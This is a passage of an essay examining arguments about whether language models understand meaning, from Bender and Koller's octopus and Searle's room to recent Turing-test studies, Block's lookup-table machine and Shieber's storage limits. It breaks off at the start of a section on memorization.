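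"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. It illustrates this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only repeat a phrase B often used, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

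Searle's room answers perfectly without understanding anything. Bender and Koller argue that their octopus would eventually give an answer that revealed its lack of understanding, which is a prediction people can test. They gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and it suggested punching the bear and running to the store. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced "eight", and they argued that no model trained only to predict text could solve the problem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that GPT-3 soon managed such sums.

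Bender and Koller also considered the objection that a large enough corpus would make up for the missing intents. They replied that however long the octopus listens, people will always have new things to say, so it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Their reply depends on the assumption that the octopus can only memorize, but in their own story it also generalizes, treating words that occur in similar contexts as interchangeable. How far such generalization can go is an empirical question.

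In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller describe a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run. They argue that it would be unfair to expect this model to execute a program, because its training data lacks the inputs and outputs. They concede that real code collections include unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, but add that a developer would have to equip the model to recognize and interpret them. Next-token training seems to make that unnecessary, because the expected output is more text for the model to predict. A real corpus contains more than Bender and Koller assume in the octopus argument, because people write down results, corrections and answers as well as questions.

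### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* "Stochastic" means governed by probability. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to what they mean.

The question in the subtitle is mostly about environmental and social harm. Training larger models uses more energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit. No one can fully document or check a huge corpus, and it still overrepresents some groups. GPT-2's corpus came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Readers also tend to assume that someone meant what a fluent text conveys,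 which makes models useful for spreading propaganda. The paper recommends that developers put more effort into choosing and documenting their data.

Someone could accept all of this and still think that large models understand language. The claim that they don't comes from Bender and Koller's argument, which applies equally to small models.

Guerzhoy interprets the parrot metaphor as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences. An n-gram model considers only a fixed number of words, so it cannot add numbers too long to fit within that limit. Modern models work differently, so the comparison needs justification. Some who deny that models understand meaning also reject it. Durt, for example, objects in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text* that repeating fragments would not explain how a model produces a sensible reply to a new prompt.

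### Word statistics in place of meaning

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), the philosopher Lisa Titus objects to using statistics about where words occur as a stand-in for what they mean. She states in a footnote that she is not objecting to the size of the models or their training data. Her objection applies to both ChatGPT and Word2Vec, a much simpler program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word.

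Titus proposes a necessary condition for understanding, the Functioning Criterion. The meanings of a system's internal states must help to causally explain its behavior. It isn't enough for the states to carry information. In Word2Vec, the difference between the vectors for "Switzerland" and "Swiss" is similar to that between "Cambodia" and "Cambodian", so subtracting vectors can complete the analogy. The vectors carry information about nationality, but Titus argues that the positions of these words in text fully explain the program's answer, and that nationality plays no part.

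Titus's main example is a well-known psychology experiment about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that three word-vector programs made the same mistake, and proposed that human judgement might work in a similar way. Titus replies that people are judging how typical Linda is of feminists, which requires knowing what a feminist is. She explains the programs' answers by the fact that certain words tend to occur together, and prefers this explanation because it is simpler.

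If Titus is right, training a model on more text would give it a better record of how people use words, which would improve its answers but not give it understanding. She doubts that human feedback changes this. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with such feedback, gave truthful answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but nearly all of the gain came from replies like "I have no comment" to questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

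The appeal to simplicity works better for Word2Vec than for a modern language model. A modern model cannot look up word counts for a new question, so it must follow some other procedure, and calling that procedure statistical does not explain what it is. Meanings could play the causal role in it that Titus requires. She grants that she has not proved that models lack understanding, and she recommends experiments that alter a model's internal states to find out what drives its answers. Her objection depends on what training produces rather than directly on the amount of data, but the amount could still matter if training on more text leads to different procedures.

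### Meaning from relations between words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, challenge the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. No object corresponds to "justice", and none could exist for "perpetual motion machine", but people understand both. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to an object. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It counts as a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. According to conceptual role theory, these connections to payment, letters and delivery make up most of the meaning of "postage stamp".

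Text contains evidence of these connections because people wrote it while thinking with the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. In their view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. People before modern chemistry were in a similar position with water, since they did not know that it was H₂O.

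In this reply, Piantadosi and Hill concede that models capture human meanings only partially, that reference matters for some concepts, and that perceiving and acting may lead to the richest understanding. They also maintain that nobody can tell what a model means by a word from its training data or design, because that depends on how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, we can't treat a token count as evidence of understanding, or infer from the kind of data that a model lacks meaning, as Bender and Koller do.

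Durt objects that relations between words are informative only to someone who already understands some of the words. He discusses the computer scientist Christopher Manning's example of the shehnai, a wind instrument. Someone who has never encountered a shehnai learns something from hearing that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, but Durt points out that this person already knows about India and oboes. Someone who knew every word only through its relations to other words would be like a person reading a Chinese book who knew all of Chinese syntax but not what any character meant.

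Some experiments that Piantadosi and Hill cite suggest that the missing knowledge may be fairly small. A model trained only on text arranged colour words much as human perception arranges colours. In related work, models needed only a few examples linking words to the world to match their existing arrangement to the real one. The relations learned from text provided most of what the models needed, but the linking examples had to come from elsewhere.

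### Reference inherited from other speakers

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that reference requires contact with the thing referred to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke sends a friend the same sentence. The ants' tracks mean nothing, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was mistaken, so his knowledge cannot connect the name to the man. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano.

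The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example shows why relations between words are not enough to determine what a word refers to. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences about "water", but they were talking about different liquids because the word had a different history on each planet. A language model's training text has such a history too, even if the model has no way to trace it, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it is wrong to call the input bare form.

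They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because that depends on whether a model counts as a member of the speech community, which they leave open. They also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Their reply gives little support to the idea that models understand, since Luke needed only a single sentence to refer to Peano and knows almost nothing about him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models produce meaningful text. If so, a model can produce meaningful sentences without much internal processing.

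### Inferential and referential meaning

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations between expressions, such as the relation between "car" and "vehicle" that lets us infer that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Referential meaning connects expressions to the world, for example "car" to actual cars. He suspects that deflationists such as Searle, Bender and Koller, and Titus would, if pressed, grant models the inferential kind. This is doubtful, because Searle described the computer's understanding as zero rather than partial, and Titus denies that a model's processing follows relations of meaning at all.

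Søgaard cites translation as evidence that language models can learn referential meaning from text. Models trained separately on two languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can match the arrangements and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how expressions relate to one another. Bender and Koller had already written in 2020 that if translation learned without paired examples ever became as accurate as translation learned with them, the lesson might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Both sides can accept the same result, so more accurate translation will not settle the disagreement.

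Søgaard claims to have evidence only for what he calls weak reference, which links words to another representation of the world, such as images or a second language. Strong reference would link words to the world itself.

Søgaard also finds that word history is not enough to explain understanding. Suppose two models learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one by associating slamming with doors and the other by associating Benny with doors. Both have the same historical connection to the text, but the first seems to understand it better. A model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would also have that connection. He therefore combines the two accounts, using history mainly for proper names and internal structure for words such as those for colours.

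Some philosophers, including Patrick Butlin, think that chatbots' words refer to things but base models' words do not, because chatbots learn from people in conversation. Søgaard imagines a base model already so good at dialogue that this training changes none of its parameters. The chatbot's words would then refer while those of an identical base model would not, which he considers absurd. But Twin Earth involves the same kind of difference, since speakers who are alike in every relevant way refer to different liquids. Anyone who accepts that example has little reason to find it absurd that, of two identical models with different histories, only one uses words that refer.

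### Which objections concern the amount of data

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments using the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can do and how much time and data they need. The classification mostly concerns producing language at a human level, which is easier to define than understanding language. The table's last column adds which of the quantities called "size" each claim involves.

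| Type of claim | What it means | Quantity involved |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program could do it | None |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but would take impossibly long | Computation |
| Unlearnable | A practical program exists, but a model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Training data |
| Beyond the model's capacity | The model cannot represent the necessary procedure | Parameters, or the design of the network |
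| Category error | It is not a computational process in the first place | None |

Only the claim of unlearnability is about data volume. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments come down to it, including some that seem to be about something else. One is the claim that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text. The parrot metaphor, understood as a comparison with n-grams, is instead a claim about capacity, and the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that mathematical insight goes beyond what any program can do is about computability.

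Bender and Koller make two different claims. They predict that a model without grounding will get things wrong about the world. This is a claim of unlearnability, and later models' ability to do arithmetic counts against part of it. They also say that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning." This is a charge of category error, and correct arithmetic is not evidence against it. Searle's argument, which Guerzhoy does not classify, is closest to a charge of category error. Titus's argument fits none of the five types well, because she sets no limit on what models can produce.

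Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024, using a formal proof, that no feasible amount of data would let a system of this kind learn to behave like a person. Guerzhoy replies that they proved only that such systems cannot learn certain functions, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. To reach their conclusion, they would also have to show that human language is one of those functions.

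### Images, actions and feedback

Many current models also train on images, and reinforcement learning lets them act and receive a result. Whether this answers the grounding objection depends on which version of the objection is meant.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of how people react in conversation. Their argument therefore does not cover most chatbots, which are also trained on human ratings. Raters reward answers that do what the user wanted, so their ratings are indirect evidence of communicative intent. A model that runs its own code during training also gets the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller's hypothetical model, trained only on Java code, lacked.

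Titus is more skeptical that images help. She admits that a picture can share properties with the thing it shows, as when a photograph of a dollar bill has square corners like the bill. But a bill photographed at an angle does not look square, and no picture has the property of being a cat. She thinks a system trained to match images with captions still uses statistics in place of meaning, because it will follow whatever patterns of pixels go with the words. Piantadosi and Hill think images enrich meanings that the model already has, and they cite findings that models trained on both pictures and text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. Mandelkern and Linzen think reference does not require images, since Luke can refer to Peano without ever having seen him.

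Searle imagined sitting inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a camera and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. If this is right, no training data would help, whether text, video or experience. But signals from the eye also reach the brain as electrical pulses, with no labels to show what they stand for, so Searle has to explain why the brain's processing produces understanding and the robot's does not. He attributes the difference to the causal powers of biological tissue but doesn't identify which of them matter, and he regards whether other materials could have them as an empirical question.

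## Judging by the answers or by how they are produced

Searle's room answers perfectly, so no conversation with it could show that it understands nothing. People who hold the performance view reject this kind of argument because they see no reason to think anything is missing if a system responds as well as a person to whatever anyone asks it.

### Turing's game and the charge of prejudice

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator makes as many mistakes as before. Most modern versions ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person. Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator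 would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. This figure was only a forecast, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues point out in *Who are you?* (2026), but people often treat it as the pass mark.

Turing thought that success in the imitation game would be enough to show thinking, but he did not require it, because a machine might think so differently from a human that the interrogator would identify it at once.

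The philosopher Michael Dummett, quoted in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a Martian who learns a human language and a robot that behaves like a speaker in every essential way. Dummett held that we could say that either knows what the words mean, with as much right as we say it of a person, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different." We judge whether other people understand English by talking to them, without examining their brains. Someone who accepts this evidence from a person but rejects it from a machine seems to apply a double standard.

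In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber compares faking an illness with faking fluency in a language. A boy can fake an illness to get out of school because an illness has a hidden cause, such as a germ, and he can cough and stay in bed without it. But suppose Pietro has talked with you for an hour in perfect Italian, and a friend says he is only pretending to be fluent, to win a scholarship for Italians. The accusation makes no sense, because talking like that is all there is to being fluent. According to the performance view, understanding is like fluency, while critics of that view think it is more like illness, which depends on a hidden cause.

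If Pietro had known exactly what you were going to say, he could have cheated by memorizing his half of the conversation without knowing any Italian. An hour of good answers is strong evidence of fluency only because nobody can prepare for everything that might come up.

### Recent Turing tests

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The program won if the interrogator chose it, so a win rate of 50 percent means that interrogators did no better than guessing.

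Some models received only a short prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background on the study. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that picks out keywords in a message and builds a stock reply around them. The table shows the win rates in 1,023 games.

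| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games overall, so interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. These games lasted only five minutes, and the median conversation had eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. According to the UC San Diego news report *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models also passed as human in conversations of this length.

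Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because training data contains much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Their games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges correctly identified the person, 16 chose ChatGPT 5.2, and 3 were undecided. With only 36 games, judges' true accuracy could be as high as about two in three. But the judges' reasons suggest that the model did mislead them. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 exchanges, and were right in two of these and wrong in 15.

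These results are better evidence of how people recognize one another than of the performance view. GPT-4.5 is a far more capable program than ELIZA, yet without the persona it did not do significantly better in either group. The persona changed the model's tone but added no knowledge or reasoning ability, and the win rate roughly doubled. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He also suggested that models can appear human but may not be able to work out how to do it. The Finnish study weakens this suggestion, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona after the researchers described the experiment to it.

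The interrogators were also not very demanding. They made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The online participants were right 72.6 percent of the time against ELIZA, so a program made of stock replies came within three percentage points of fulfilling Turing's forecast.

Researchers can make the imitation game harder. In a test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a system built from ten years of one author's messages could pass as that author among friends and colleagues. The judges chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In 10 rounds between the system and friends imitating the author, they chose the system 7 times. Neither result differs clearly from chance. Someone who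 holds the performance view can always ask for better judges and longer conversations, but Block's argument applies even to the best test imaginable.

### A definition without a judge

Block defends a form of the process view that he calls psychologism, on which whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. This means that two systems could behave identically, and would still have done so if people had asked them something else, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. He uses "intelligent" to mean able to think or reason, not cleverer than others. He argues for psychologism by attacking the most defensible version of the opposing view he can construct.

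Block starts by revising the Turing test. If intelligence means passing the test, the test cannot be wrong, even when a machine passes by luck. It is better to define intelligence as a disposition to pass, but this definition still relies on a human judge, who may be too strict or too gullible. A strict judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style is machinelike. As an example of gullibility, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, a program he had written. Block therefore drops the judge and requires the replies themselves to be sensible. He doubts that anyone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it can be done.

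Defining intelligence as a disposition to answer sensibly is not quite right either, because an intelligent person may be paralyzed or may find it useful to play dumb. Such a person has the capacity to answer sensibly but is not disposed to.

The result is what Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. It defines conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli. No real test could establish that a system has this capacity, because a judge can ask only some of the questions the definition covers. The definition avoids the usual objections to behaviorism, the view that mental states are just ways of behaving. For instance, a person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could fake it perfectly.

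### The machine with every conversation in memory

Block then describes a machine that does that. A person can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, and English has a limited number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers writing a sensible reply for every point in each conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they answer as his Aunt Bertha would.

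The programmers arrange the replies as a tree. Suppose the judge begins with "Do you like opera?" The machine finds the branch for that sentence and prints the reply stored there. Below that reply is a branch for each sentence the judge might type next. The machine finds the matching branch, prints its reply, and repeats this until the hour is up. It only matches sentences and copies out stored replies, so it is a lookup table whose input is the whole conversation so far.

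This machine is intelligent under the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, no capacity for sensible behavior is enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its behavior also matters. He thinks the problem extends beyond conversation. Eyes and ears can distinguish only a limited number of inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle write a table that would make a robot act intelligently in every situation.

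Shieber traces the basic idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, who noted in 1956 that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition without thinking in any ordinary sense. Block later showed that the problem remains even after all the test's other flaws are fixed.

His argument is also narrower than Searle's. Block thinks that some programs could be intelligent and claims only that this one would not be.

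### Borrowed intelligence and the missing richness

We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, but Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performance that misleads, so he does not have to change its meaning. He supports this with a story about chess, which a colleague told him was true. A man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Once we find this out, we stop admiring his play, although his moves are the same.

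Jones needs the grandmasters to see the board, and a two-way radio gives sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Block's machine differs because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never hear the judge. The machine itself therefore has the capacity to reply, even if the intelligence is not its own.

Another objection is that the same could be said of any artificial intelligence, since people design them all. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is its own even though its parents helped develop it. But if his table-driven machine makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that point in the conversation.

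This distinction matters for language models because people wrote most of the text they learned from. A model that repeats a pun from its training text is like Block's machine, while one that makes a new pun using a method it learned in training is more like the child. The fact that people wrote the training text doesn't settle which comparison fits a given model.

Block takes Dummett's charge of prejudice seriously and responds with his own example of Martians. They trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if engineers had made a different choice at every step. Block says that denying the Martians' intelligence for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism", which psychologism does not require. He claims only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce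 intelligence, so any number of other kinds could still produce it.

Block says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more than that, but he compares himself to someone who hears a definition of life that would make paper clips alive. That person can reject the definition without having a better one.

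That is enough to refute a definition, but not to settle harder cases. Everyone agrees that paper clips aren't alive, but people disagree about viruses, and to settle that they need an account of what life is. People also disagree about whether language models understand, which makes the models much more like the virus than the paper clip. Block says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow intelligence from. His objection must then be that looking up answers is too simple a process, rather than that the answers are secondhand, and he doesn't say how much more complex the process would have to be.

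### A reply from the behaviorist side

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is not intelligent but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), he argues that its linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example supports a form of behaviorism instead of refuting it. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside.

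Asking the machine about its surroundings illustrates this. A person in the room can tell you whether it has started to rain, or whether someone has just dropped a glass. The programmers wrote the machine's replies long before, so it can only guess or make excuses. Block considers a related worry, that the machine would know nothing of recent events, and replies that it could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has had no news for 25 years. This reply doesn't cover questions about surroundings, because Crusoe can still say what is in front of him.

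Block's table-driven robot is meant to close this gap. It has cameras and microphones, and its table pairs each possible history of sights and sounds with an action, so it would mention the rain. Anyone who judges by behavior alone would have to accept this robot as intelligent or find something else it does wrong. Ben-Yami's reply is therefore stronger against the conversational machine than against the robot. It also gives us a reason to be cautious about text-only tests, since a typed conversation leaves out most of what we usually see people do with words.

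### The size of the table

Suppose the judge speaks 20 times and can choose from $10^{10}$ possible sentences each time. That is a low estimate, since a ten-word sentence with only ten choices for each word already gives as many. The tree then needs

$$\left(10^{10}\right)^{20} = 10^{200}$$

branches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites an upper limit from cosmology of about $10^{122}$ bits for any observable process. Even at one bit per branch, the tree would need $10^{78}$ times as much storage as that. It would exceed the limit at the thirteenth turn.

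Block himself considers a larger estimate. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. His tree is much smaller than a full list of these because it stores only one reply to each of the judge's sentences. If half of the 100 sentences are the judge's, the tree has $10^{750}$ branches, which is still far too many to build.

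Shieber turned the calculation around and asked how long a test such a machine could pass. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, so speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. A test lasting $t$ seconds then has $2^{16.7t}$ possible courses. If the machine can store $S$ bits, and needs at least one bit for each course, the longest test it can pass is

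$$t = \frac{\log_2 S}{16.7}$$

Extra storage hardly helps, because the length of the test grows only with the logarithm of the storage. Shieber imagines a machine that fills the whole universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about $10^{-35}$ meters. That gives almost $10^{184}$ bits, enough for a test of 37 seconds. A universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add only 0.6 seconds.

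However, most of that storage is too far away to use. A signal from the edge of the universe would take billions of years to arrive, long after the test had ended. If Shieber counts only storage that the machine can reach during the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. Physicists studying quantum gravity have argued that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which would lower the limit to 18 seconds. For a store one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimeter, a density closer to real technology, the limit is 5.6 seconds, enough time for about 19 words.

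Shieber concludes that a test this short is not a Turing test and that Block's objection therefore fails. His figures assume continuous speech, which is faster than typed chat. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator. With $10^{10}$ options for each of the interrogator's messages, a tree for such a conversation needs $10^{40}$ branches. This is within Aaronson's limit, but at one bit per branch and a terabit per cubic centimeter, the tree would take up about nine times the volume of the Earth, so no program passed even these short tests with a complete table.

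### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. The neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable exception refutes such a claim. In the same way, someone who defines a bachelor as an unmarried man under three meters tall is wrong, even if no man ever grows that tall.

Block suggests that the machine might even be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, there would be no limit to how much information could fit into a space the size of a head. His argument does not need this suggestion, which is hard to reconcile with the surface-area limit that Shieber uses. He also points out that the machine only has to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject. Programmers could limit the vocabulary to the 850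 words of Basic English, or combine a small number of trees with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. He admits that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence."

In the San Diego experiment, ELIZA, a program that relies on a bag of tricks, won 23 percent of its games. A modern version with some prepared conversations would presumably do better, particularly against judges who stick to small talk. A judge who asks unusual questions would be much harder to prepare for.

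Shieber uses this point to defend the test. He imagines a judge who draws questions at random from all those anyone could ask. Suppose a machine can answer fewer than half of these questions sensibly. The probability that it nevertheless gives sensible answers to more than three-quarters of a sample of $k$ questions is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

For 100 questions this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in $10^{27}$. A long enough test can therefore establish a general capacity with near certainty, although the judge sees only a tiny part of it. The bound depends on random sampling, but real interrogators don't choose their questions at random. They ask mostly about jobs, hobbies and feelings, which are the topics a programmer would prepare first.

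Random questions alone do not rule out Block's full table, which has a good answer to everything. To rule it out, Shieber adds to the definition the condition that the system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The table breaks this condition because every extra turn multiplies its size by $10^{10}$. Any machine that passes a test of more than a minute in our universe must meet the condition, because a machine that needed exponentially growing storage would not fit in the universe.

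Block had already considered a similar amendment, suggested to him by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He replied that anyone who accepts it has conceded his point, because a limit on storage or search is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also argued that forbidding explosive methods altogether may exclude people, whose brains may use such methods on small enough problems, while allowing them as long as they remain practical may admit some version of his machine.

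Block is right that behavior does not by definition amount to intelligence. The strict performance view, on which it doesn't matter how a system does what it does, cannot explain why his machine seems so stupid. Shieber accepts that such a machine is conceivable but argues that, because storage is limited, passing a real test is still excellent evidence that a system isn't one. He claims only to have answered this objection, not to have proved that the test is sufficient for intelligence. On his account, good answers count because they are evidence about the process that produced them.

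### What a compact program must contain

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, made the same point with arithmetic in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). He replaces Searle's Chinese room with one where someone who cannot add must use a book to find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every possible problem with its answer would need $10^{200}$ entries, as many as the tree of conversations above. A book that fits in the room cannot list them all, but it can explain in a page or two how to add two digits, carry the one and move to the next column.

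If the person memorizes this book, as Searle imagined doing with his rules for Chinese, they have learned to add. Searle's argument depends on a rule book that someone could memorize and follow without coming to understand Chinese. Levesque's example shows that we cannot assume such a book is possible, because any book that let someone add without understanding addition would be too big to exist.

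The example should change how we picture the room. Most people who hear Searle's story imagine something like a phrase book, which could not produce the room's answers. But the example does not show that Chinese is like addition. A person who follows the carrying procedure may get every sum right and still not know what a number is or why the procedure works. Levesque can say that this person knows how to add, which was the ability in question. Searle would say that the rules for Chinese give him only an ability with symbols.

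Aaronson reports a general version of this argument, which several critics have made against Searle. They concede that a giant lookup table would not understand its answers, but they call it a philosophical fiction. They argue that if a compact and efficient program gave equally good answers, we could explain its small size only by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning, and much else we expect to find in a mind.

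Computer scientists usually call a program efficient if the time or memory it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. With an exponential method, each additional digit multiplies the work by a fixed factor. If a method takes $2^n$ steps, going from 100 to 200 digits multiplies the work by about $10^{30}$. The lookup table for conversation also grows exponentially.

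Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but does not endorse its conclusion about minds. That conclusion would mean that a table and a compact program that give the same answers differ in whether they are conscious or intelligent, and that the program is conscious because it is efficient. He says this would flatter his pride as a specialist in efficiency, and that he is reluctant to take a position on such a serious question.

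Aaronson himself uses the table against people, Penrose among them, who say that no computer could ever pass a Turing test. Two people exchange only a finite number of bits before deciding that the other is conscious, at most $10^{20}$ by Aaronson's generous estimate. A table of all possible exchanges up to that length is finite, so a program that passes the test exists as a mathematical object. To show that computers cannot pass, one must therefore argue that every such program would be too large, too slow or too hard to find. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of a proof, since mathematicians cannot yet prove even far simpler claims of the same kind.

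His caution about consciousness is reasonable, but a weaker conclusion does follow. A compact program that answers well over an enormous range of questions must use regularities in those questions, because it is too small to handle each one separately. When the questions are sums, the regularities are the rules of place value. In conversation, they might be facts about the things people discuss, or patterns in how people put words together, as Titus would expect. We can't tell which from the program's size, only that they must be good enough to produce the answers.

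Block describes a computer that could be efficient without being intelligent. It predicts your replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. Because it solves the same equations again and again, its storage need not grow explosively as the conversation goes on. Block thought this computer would arguably not be intelligent, because it would only be calculating what you would do when you think. Many people have the opposite intuition, since the calculation seems to reproduce every step of your thinking. Block later told Shieber that his claim went too far. If he had kept to it, his position would have been hard to distinguish from Searle's, and no fact about the processing could have counted in a program's favor.

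Language models are much closer to the compact program than to the table. The parameters of Olmo 3 32B take up about $5 \times 10^{11}$ bits at the usual 16 bits each. By Shieber's figure of 5 bits a word, a ten-word reply takes 50 bits. A table with one such reply for each of $10^{10}$ possible opening sentences would fill that space and cover only the judge's first sentence, whereas the model can continue a conversation for hundreds of turns.

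So a language model cannot be Block's machine, but it could resemble his hybrid of stored conversations and tricks. Such a program would do well on familiar topics and fail on unusual ones, and a short, friendly chat would be a poor way to detect it.

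## How much a model can store, and when it stops storing

Any training text that a language model has stored must be in its parameters, and researchers have measured how much text parameters can hold. This capacity limits how far a model could rely on stored answers, but a model can still store a good deal of text.

### Measuring memorization by compression

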